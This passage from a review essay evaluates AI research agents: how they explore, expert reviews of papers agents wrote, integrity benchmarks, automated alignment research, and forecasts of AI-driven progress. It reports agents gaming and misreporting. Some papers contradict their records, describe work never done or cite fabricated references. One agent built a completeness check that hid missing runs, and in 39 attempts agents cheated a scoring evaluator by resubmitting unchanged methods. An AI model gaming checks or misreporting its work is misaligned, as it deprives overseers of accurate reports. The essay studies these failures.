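The first four correlations in the "all tasks" column are statistically significant, and Zou and colleagues conclude that successful agents improve early and explore in a focused way. The strongest correlation is partly to be expected, since a run with a high final score usually has a high average too. The correlations for reach and effective dimensions are small and not significant within either the dense or the sparse tasks, so they may largely reflect differences between tasks. An early first improvement may also be a sign of an easy task,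 and on the sparse tasks it didn't predict the final score. The number of tokens an agent used had no correlation with its score.

AdaptiveSearch, an agent that applies this explanation, is a more direct test of it. It starts as a greedy search. If its best score rises by no more than 2.5 points in 50 steps, it permanently switches to searching up to three branches. These start from its best versions, and each must begin with a different kind of idea. AdaptiveSearch had the highest average of the seven agents and came first or second on both groups of tasks. It is a simple example of useful feedback because it uses the results of the run to decide how to search next.

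However, its lead over The AI Scientist v2 is only 1.5 points, and its designers tested it on the same 18 tasks that they got the idea from. It also had the advantage of using data from the earlier runs. It judged whether a branch had stayed too close to the starting program by using the greatest distance that any agent had reached on that task in those runs. A test on new tasks would show how much of the lead remains.

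### Does a wider range of ideas help?

The number of distinct kinds of program had no correlation with success in these runs, but other studies have found that diversity helps. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, reported better results for agents with more varied experiments. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, found the same in 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle contests. They looked at the first five ideas in each run and noted the type of model the agent planned to train. They then calculated the entropy of these types,

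H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use type i. If eight types are equally common, H is 3, and if sixteen are, it is 4.

Entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of contests in which the agent won a medal. But the agents fell into two clusters, with those built on stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, trying an average of 3.5 types per contest and those built on weaker models trying 2.8. A stronger model may both think of more approaches and write better code, so the correlation doesn't show that trying more varied approaches leads to more medals.

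Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore tested DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the contests, comparing the normal prompts, which encouraged variety, with altered prompts that asked for similar ideas. The medal rate was lower with the altered prompts, falling from 45.5% to 38.6% with one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

About half of the fall came from two contests on converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to train the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had also tried something else. Diversity helped because the agents couldn't always get an approach to work. If an agent has a 40% chance of failing to implement a given approach, five ideas that share that approach will all fail 40% of the time, while five ideas with unrelated approaches will all fail only about 1% of the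 time (0.4⁵).

Asking for similar ideas did harm, but a test in the paper's appendix suggests that the usual encouragement of variety added nothing. Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed every prompt that encouraged variety, without asking for similar ideas, and the first scaffold still won medals in about 45% of attempts. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.05 to 2, and the medal rate stayed between 44% and 46%.

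A new prompt may also affect how the agent writes code, so a cleaner experiment would change only the ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses one model to propose ideas and another to implement them. Training only the first model raised the scores, so better ideas can help even when the model implementing them stays the same. The training changed the quality of the ideas and not just their variety.

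### Narrower than human research

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers. They asked five idea-generating systems to propose new research ideas based on groups of five related papers. The systems ran on GPT-5.4 and four smaller open models, and produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Tang and Yang measured the distance between texts by turning each one into a list of numbers, as Zou and colleagues did with code.

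| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most common keywords next year that they cover | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were more alike than the human papers in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. They also stayed closer to the papers they started from. Part of that difference may come from how the human papers were chosen. They were later papers that cite at least one of the starting papers, and researchers often cite a paper for a minor detail, so some may have little to do with the original topic.

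Telling a system to be original seems to have limited effect. Agent Laboratory's prompt requires ideas "unlike anything seen before", and its ideas were further from the starting papers than those from a single plain request (0.382 compared with 0.265). But they were no more varied (0.541 compared with 0.546), so the system seems to have moved away from the papers in much the same directions each time.

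Stronger models may not make the ideas more varied. GPT-5.4 produced the least varied ideas of the five models. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* similarly reports that stronger models give better individual ideas but add less and less variety.

This narrowing is compatible with the benefit of diversity on MLE-bench, because agents that try more approaches can do better than other agents even if all of them range less widely than human researchers. The two studies also define success differently. Well-known methods often win medals in Kaggle contests, so an agent needs only enough variety to find one it can get to work. After that, narrowing can be sensible. The agents in Li's 10,469 experiments settled on one feature extractor because it was clearly the best. Narrowing is riskier in open-ended research, where many agents may propose the same next step and leave the rest of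 a field unexplored.

Tang and Yang didn't carry out the ideas, so their study doesn't show whether the narrower ones would have worked less well. Safe ideas do have the advantage of being feasible. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), the idea-generating parts of end-to-end research agents produced the most feasible proposals of any method tested. With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's proposals were also the least original. But the paper's own system scored higher than The AI Scientist for novelty of method, and its ideas won more comparisons than those of any other AI method when an agent carried them out on two benchmarks.

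### Making agents record their beliefs

Ordinary logs are hard to analyse because hypotheses and conclusions are scattered through long passages of text. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) introduced in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gives the agent tools for recording them as it works:

1. The agent states a hypothesis and how probable it thinks the hypothesis is. It can propose something new, refine an earlier hypothesis or merge several.
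2. It runs a test and attaches the result as evidence.
3. If the evidence passes a validation check, the agent can change the probability. Otherwise the probability stays the same.
4. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. If it can't test the hypothesis further, it sets it aside and gives a reason.

The agent lowered its probability for one hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A researcher reading the record can dispute that ratio, which is much harder with an ordinary log.

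Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about crystals. A fixed computer model predicts which structure each compound prefers, and the agent had to find the rule behind the predictions. They ran this agent three times, along with three runs of an agent that had the same computational tools but only made and revised plans. The planning agent spent 83% of its coded steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. The agent with the protocol followed new evidence with a change of belief 78% of the time. This difference is unsurprising because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs, and it doesn't show that this agent reached better answers.

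The agent did reject some hypotheses after testing them. In a task on how atoms arrange themselves in double perovskites, a family of crystals, it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, refuted that too, and turned to a different explanation. But it never overturned a hypothesis that started above 0.7. As Takahara and Mizoguchi point out, the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

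The best evidence for the final rules is that the agent used them to predict the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined. Whether those predictions are right doesn't depend on what the agent says it believes.

### Whether the written reasons drive the choices

The probabilities in the protocol are still the agent's own reports, and like any written reason, the agent may write them after it has made its choice. An agent may also use a result without mentioning it. Ríos-García and colleagues told Claude to label only what the text stated, which prevents guesses about hidden reasoning but means that such an agent would count as having ignored the result.

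Their results give some reason to doubt that the written reasoning mattered much. They coded logs from only one of the two scaffolds, in which the agent writes out its reasoning alongside each command. In the other, the agent issues commands in a structured form, without the same explicit reasoning steps. The two scaffolds performed almost the same, but the first should have done clearly better if written reasons were essential to good choices.

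Another of their experiments shows that the contents of a log can affect what an agent does next. They started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones, including the reasoning, the commands and fresh results from running those commands. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to help. On the harder tasks, success rose only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run. When the agent received nearly all of a failed run, success fell to 12% or less on the two tasks of identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure.

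Ríos-García and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong reasoning anchors the agent. But the copied steps also changed the agent's situation. In the ion task, a failed run may have used up the sample before the new agent started. A better test would keep the commands and results and change only the written reasoning. If the agent then chose the same experiments, the reasoning would have had little influence on them.

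Actions can be clear evidence that an agent failed to learn. When the Amazon agent went back to a training length that its notes warned against, it wasn't using the warning, whatever it wrote. A change of direction after a bad result is weaker evidence of learning, because the agent might have changed direction anyway. A reader can compare how often the agent changes direction after good and bad results. If it does so 60% of the time after bad results and 55% after good ones, the results are having little effect. A large difference would suggest that the agent responds to its results, though not that it responds well.

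Tests that reverse the evidence, like Zhang and Li's, can show whether an agent responds to evidence, and they don't rely on anything the agent says. Developers could also build a test into normal operation by hiding the latest result from the agent at a random tenth of steps. They could then check in the log whether the agent's next experiment turned out better when it had seen the result.

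## Expert review of research that agents conducted on their own

Most of the agents described so far had a benchmark that could score an attempt within minutes or hours, but open-ended research has no such quick score. Suppose the operators of the bus agent ask why passengers stop using it after a week. A research agent must decide which explanations are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an idea. It can't try a hundred answers and keep the best one, because nobody can rank them without doing much of the research. A poor choice of experiment therefore does more harm than it would on a benchmark, where a low score would soon rule it out.

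Developers have tested research agents by submitting papers the agents wrote to conferences. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an acceptance is weak evidence of an agent's research ability. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers also don't have to disclose rejected papers.

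Kirgis and colleagues propose "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote it grade the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

### Two unpublished papers

The first question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control and combine its personality traits. The second was how to build an alarm for when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for its own use, separate credit for graphics cards, and full web access.

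The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents therefore knew enough to start the projects well, but they made poor use of the evidence that followed.

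The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could provide the alarm. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "proof by example". He agreed that the signals it had tried don't work, but the agent was wrong to generalise from them and stop looking. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. A later test against a rival method overturned the agent's main claim.

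Both agents relied heavily on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, which are a poor basis for giving up on an idea. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the idea still has a 33% chance of being right. If the experiment could detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would reduce that chance to 7%.

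The agents also sent drafts for criticism to a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewers. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, including one about the hand-picked personality traits. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

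Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of judgement, creative problem solving and backtracking, though some co-authors think the agents were locked into their first conclusions. The design may also have encouraged negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and couldn't report that they had failed.

### How much two rejections can show

Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that figure were right for each paper, there would be a 49% chance that both failed. The low scores and the similar mistakes are stronger evidence than the two rejections.

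The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, said in a side comment that it "basically misses the point of our paper". But the AI reviewers, which had no paper of their own to defend, made many of the same criticisms. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. They released the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

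A reader of the same article pointed out in a comment that the experiment tests the scaffold as well as the model, since planning and budgeting depend on both. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a dataset where the change over time or place was real rather than artificial, but it made no new contribution either.

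### Fifteen directions set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark and tests newer models. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, provided unpublished ways to follow up their own papers. The 15 directions include finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate and testing a hypothesis about colour vision. The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to establish. This is a narrower test of judgement than the shadow evaluations because the agents didn't choose the direction, but they still had to design the method and experiments.

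Nine agents each wrote 15 papers with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, usually because the paper didn't match the code, contradicted the recorded results or reported work the agent hadn't done. The table gives the results for the Claude and GPT models.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers that passed the whole integrity check |
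| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |

The shadow evaluations tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are no longer the best models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra met more of the conditions in both groups, so newer models might also do better in a shadow evaluation.

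The zero pass rate makes the agents look worse than they are, because one missed condition fails a whole paper. If a paper had to meet 20 independent conditions and had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only about 3% of the time. The most common failure was inadequate files or records, such as a missing plan that the agent should have written before its tests. This affected 128 papers, while 83 missed the scientific targets. Under a looser standard of meeting 90% of the scientist's success conditions, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed. The benchmark includes no human-written papers for comparison.

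GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so some of its lead could come from favoring its own work. Lee and colleagues had it grade each paper four times and counted a condition as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same papers, the judge also had to justify each verdict in writing and cite the evidence.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found some of the same problems that Kirgis and colleagues had found. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak checks of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments with four types of function at two sizes but scheduled only one size. It built its completeness check from that schedule, so the check showed that all 41 runs were finished.

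In 34 attempts, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but carried on instead of fixing the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that missed its main target and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. It made substantial attempts to improve the method, then wrote a paper centred on the shortfall. The paper reported the failure honestly, but no deadline had forced the agent to stop. However, for any given agent, papers that took more time were no better on average.

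The two studies reached different results on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in their agents' final papers, while every Opus 4.8 paper in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check, 12 of them because of numbers that contradicted the records. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five invented or misreported results. Their review also looked for attempts to mislead, whereas the *Into the Unknown* benchmark counts careless mismatches too.

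### Papers that look better than the research

Reviewers who read only the paper can miss such problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* with ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which agents choose an idea within a broad topic, run the experiments and write the paper. Three agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers.

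The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, scored the papers from 0 to 10. AI agents then reviewed them again with access to the code and logs.

| Agent | Score from manuscript | Score with code and logs | Papers whose results don't match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
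| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission (5.42) to ICLR, another leading conference. But this reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones, scoring accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The same system had recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations, and both agents relied too heavily on its recommendations.

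Zhang and colleagues inspected every paper and its files and concluded that none meets the standard of a leading conference. Codex's papers were the most honest, but many were pilot studies too small to answer their questions. The lower scores in the second review don't by themselves show that the agents are worse than people, because the reviewers never examined the code and logs behind human papers. The agents' papers also cost only about $9 each, and several newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced them.

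*ScientistTwo* (2026) reports much better results for a more recent agent. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, accepted 91.9% of the agent's papers, and *ScientistTwo* claims that they meet the standard for acceptance at leading AI conferences. Their average review score was 7.5, compared with 3.8 for an earlier system, ScientistOne. This may be real progress, but the acceptance rate is only as reliable as the reviewer. Experts could determine whether the progress is real by inspecting the code as well as the papers.

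### A society of 936 agents

Hiding the author's identity removes one objection to the shadow evaluations. A team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, hid it in a study of 936 agents. Over twelve weeks, the agents produced 936 studies in 35 laboratories run by people, and exchanged messages, code and reviews. People chose the broad themes, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, according to Times Higher Education. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

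Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 similar human preprints without knowing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for matching claims to evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

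The study's own results give reason to doubt these ratings. The Gemini models read only the text, and in another test all 21 text-only AI judges failed a simple comparison with scrambled text. In the agents' own journal, text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Agents were much more reliable when they could run the code.

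A separate comparison found a much larger difference in originality between agthe agents' and human research on continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of the agents' 125 studies, 20% introduced a new concept, such as a method, benchmark or problem setting, compared with 89% of 166 human papers (Maier gives 90%). A proposed solution beat the strongest existing method in 11% of the agents' studies and 76% of the human papers.

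The human papers had already passed peer review at major conferences, which favours new methods, while the agents' studies had not been selected at all. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions. Keeping the best 32% of the agents' studies would leave 40, and if those included all 25 with a new concept, the share with a new concept would rise to about 62%. Selection at that rate could therefore explain much of the gap but not all of it, although human work is also selected before submission, since researchers abandon many projects.

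Other findings concern judgement more directly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed, much as the TabPFN agent had done. In controlled trials, agents that saw each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports a similar weakness in a creative search with no fixed target. Its agents often noticed interesting patterns but were more likely than people to get stuck on them.

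Another group of agents had more success in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026). They worked together in an environment called Station, where a supervisor and regular periods of reflection encouraged them to keep exploring. Du and Chung gave them the main questions of three papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation, without web access, and counted how many of the original findings they rediscovered. On two further questions, some of the agents' discoveries closely matched findings published after the models' training data ended.

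Du and Chung conclude that agents can make meaningful progress on open-ended questions in a suitable environment. Their method has an advantage over the shadow evaluations, since a finding counts whether or not the reviewer likes the paper. But a count of rediscovered findings doesn't show whether the agents could tell those findings apart from less important ones. The questions may also have helped the agents, because people chose them after learning what research on them had found.

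### Research with a score to improve

The strongest evidence of success comes from research that can be scored quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed both shadow evaluations. Chen and Kirchner worked on the project at Anthropic. The agents looked for training methods that reduce one of ten faults in small language models, such as deception, flattering agreement with users or obeying disguised harmful requests.

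Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A training method that raises a model's refusal rate on disguised harmful requests from 40% to 70% achieves half of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean of these improvements across the benchmarks, so a method that improves two results but leaves a third unchanged scores zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

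Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method, and posted their results for the others. Across all the experiments, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

For all ten faults, the best method on the benchmarks reduced the fault, including on a held-out benchmark. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on larger models and did better than no intervention on almost every fault in simulated conversations. The gains were therefore not only due to selecting methods that had scored well by chance. In an early test on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% for alignment in the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the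 released version.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose 30 methods for seven of the faults, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of these faults, however, no human idea both improved the benchmarks and preserved general ability. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

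Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results and could not revise it, while the agents could learn from every trial. The agents' score for each fault was also the highest from about 150 methods, and if the scores are noisy, picking the highest overstates how well the agents did. The best human idea for each fault was picked from only about four, because the 30 human ideas were spread across seven faults.

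Selection alone could produce a large difference in this comparison. If the agents' methods and the human ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0. The agents overtook the human ideas well before they had tried 150 methods. But if they tried methods at a steady rate over 48 hours, they needed about 20 to 30, which is still many more than four. A fairer test would let the researchers run as many experiments as the agents and revise their ideas after each one.

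The agents' choices were at least partly informed, however. On two of the faults, they switched to a different type of training after it had performed better. On flattery, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents couldn't read one another's results, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the survey of earlier research. Each figure comes from a single run, so these drops are only suggestive evidence that feedback and prior knowledge helped.

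Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and 30 from directions the agents chose themselves. Both groups did about equally well. The agents may choose directions as well as people do, or the starting point may have mattered little because the agents had so many trials and were allowed to abandon a poor idea.

Opus 4.8's different results in the two studies suggest that a quick, trustworthy score matters a great deal, though the scaffolds differed too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in research without such a score, agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Agents that did have a score sometimes tried to exploit it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result.

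### Original ideas and informed choices

Several of these studies count new ideas, but a choice can be well informed without being original. Replicating a doubtful result is often the best next experiment, and a standard remedy is often the right one to try first. Original work can also be weaker in other ways, as with the personality paper, which got 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 for quality. The agents' low share of new concepts in continual learning is therefore evidence that they rarely proposed new ideas, but not that they chose their experiments badly.

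A study could more easily isolate an agent's judgement by having the agent rank its ideas before any experiments, then testing a random sample of those ideas on equal budgets. If the highly ranked ideas did no better than the rest, the agent's judgement would add nothing, however original the ideas were. None of the studies in this section ran this test.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents have to be more original. Without this requirement, the agents mostly followed the existing literature. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers. A language model rated the novelty of the winning methods for flattery and power seeking at 39 and 42, about the same as the human ideas (36 and 41). When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that the language model rated as sufficiently novel, these scores rose to 64 and 66. The more novel methods did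 at least as well on the benchmarks, but in simulated conversations they worked much better against power seeking and worse against flattery.

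## What search and informed choice each imply for the pace of AI progress

Search and informed choice can produce the same gain today and still lead to different forecasts, because they depend on different resources. Search speeds up when a system can afford more tests, and informed choice speeds up when its proposals improve. A simple model puts the two on one scale:

expected gain per round = μ + σ × m(n)

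Here μ is the average effect of an edit, σ is the standard deviation of the effects, n is the number of edits the system tests in a round, and m(n) is the expected best of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If σ is 2 points, testing 100 edits instead of 10 adds about 1.9 points, because m(n) rises from 1.54 to 2.51. Knowledge that raised μ by 1.9 points would add as much without extra tests.

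Each further point gained through search takes more trials than the last. Another 1.9 points would take about 2,300 trials, whereas improving the average edit by another 1.9 points would add 1.9 points at any number of trials.

The model assumes that the effects of edits are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the evaluator measures them exactly. Noisy scores reduce the gain from extra trials but not the gain from a better average edit. Adding up gains over many rounds also requires the average and spread of the effects to stay the same as the agent improves.

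In real research, most edits may do almost nothing while a few matter a lot. Suppose 1 edit in 100 gains 20 points and the other 99 behave as before. The expected best result is 4.7 points after 10 trials and 14.5 after 100, so the extra 90 trials add nearly 10 points, compared with 1.9 without the rare edit. Knowledge still helps, because an editor that proposes the rare edit twice as often needs about half as many trials to find it.

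The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of how large real gains are. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that records since January 2025 had cut training time by 57% in many steps, none larger than 8% (METR, 2026). *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that an earlier record cut training time by 21% with Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights. Records leave out the many attempts that failed, so they don't show how the effects of all edits are distributed.

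### What to watch in a forecast

Search makes faster progress when more computing power is available for experiments and when tests are fast, cheap and reliable. Speed matters most, because many small rounds that each start from the last winner gain far more than one large round. A five-minute test allows 288 rounds a day, while a twelve-hour test allows two. Extra chips let the system run more tests at once but often can't shorten each test. If a developer tripled its computing power and tested 300 edits per round instead of 100, each round would gain only about 0.7 points more.

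Progress by informed choice gets more from each experiment, so a forecaster should watch the quality of the average proposal before selection. If a system can afford only one test per round, m(n) is zero and the model's whole expected gain comes from the average edit. (A system that can reject a harmful edit still gains 0.8 points on average from a single blind one.)

Gains from informed choice may also compound. If each generation of models chose experiments 10% better than the last, the tenth successor would choose 2.6 times as well as the original. The evidence for this is thin so far. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, better parent agents did not make better edits, although the same model diagnosed the failures throughout.

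Progress from search can compound too. Better agents may write faster tests and break fewer programs, and the money they earn can buy more chips. A developer that relies entirely on search could therefore still speed up, but each speedup would require more tests or faster ones.

### Running out of easy gains

The gain-per-round model lets a search continue forever at the same rate, which is unrealistic. Cunningham and Shetty instead picture the possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only a share λ near the ground. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, the share left on the tree is

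λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Suppose an agent works alone and can reach half of the apples, and that r_A x_A is 3 after it spends the first $1,000. By then it has picked 47.5% of all the apples. It picks only another 2.4% of them with the next $1,000, and it can't pick more than 50% on any budget.

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to the human pace. Extrapolating from an agent's first week would therefore greatly overestimate later progress. They estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by about a week of professional work, though elsewhere they put it at about a month. Running the agent twice would not double that gain. The model assumes undirected search, in which finding one improvement gives no hint about where the next one is, and they are unsure how much directed search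 would change the results.

AI progress could keep accelerating if each generation of agents found enough new improvements. Cunningham and Shetty measure ability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of that length helps produce more than one further doubling in the next generation.

METR's speedrun experiment is consistent with the idea that gains run out quickly. Six agents, each built on a different model, started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and spent up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the programs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

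METR estimates, from interviews with two leading contributors, that people need about $2,500 of working time for each 1% improvement. At that rate, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets up to $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to $2,300. Above those limits, people were better value. The limits depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, they would fall to $120 and $160. The starting record also included improvements that agents had already made, which left fewer easy ones.

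GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different values for the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described such changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The GPT-5.5 change he liked best came after the agent measured how long each part of a training step took and found that loading the data was slow. It rewrote that part for a gain of about 0.4%. One run can contain both a long search and an informed choice, and you can't tell from the final speed-up alone how much each contributed.

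Search gains more where people have done less tuning. Cunningham and Shetty report that Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%. Only about 1 in 35 changes helped, each by roughly half a percent, but each test took little enough compute to make the search worthwhile.

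### Research taste as a limit on speed

Research taste is the part of informed choice that matters most to forecasters, because laboratories still rely on people for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes taste as judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end.

Forecasters can treat taste in choosing research directions as a task that only people can do. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes 6.9 times as fast (1 / (0.05 + 0.095)). Even if everything else took no time, the work could go at most 20 times as fast.

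A forecast can also treat taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. If better choices double the average gain per experiment, a laboratory makes twice the progress with the same computing power. Under this assumption, AI systems with better taste than people could raise the pace well beyond the limit of 20.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI's contribution to AI research would make progress accelerate with no growth in other inputs, such as researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1:

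return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They put the first at 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, because the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises by about that many points whenever the computing power used in training grows by a factor of 2.7. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

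The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, and working time is only one input to research, so the true return over this period was probably below 9%.

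The inputs are too uncertain for a firm verdict:

- Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a return of 9% would exceed it.
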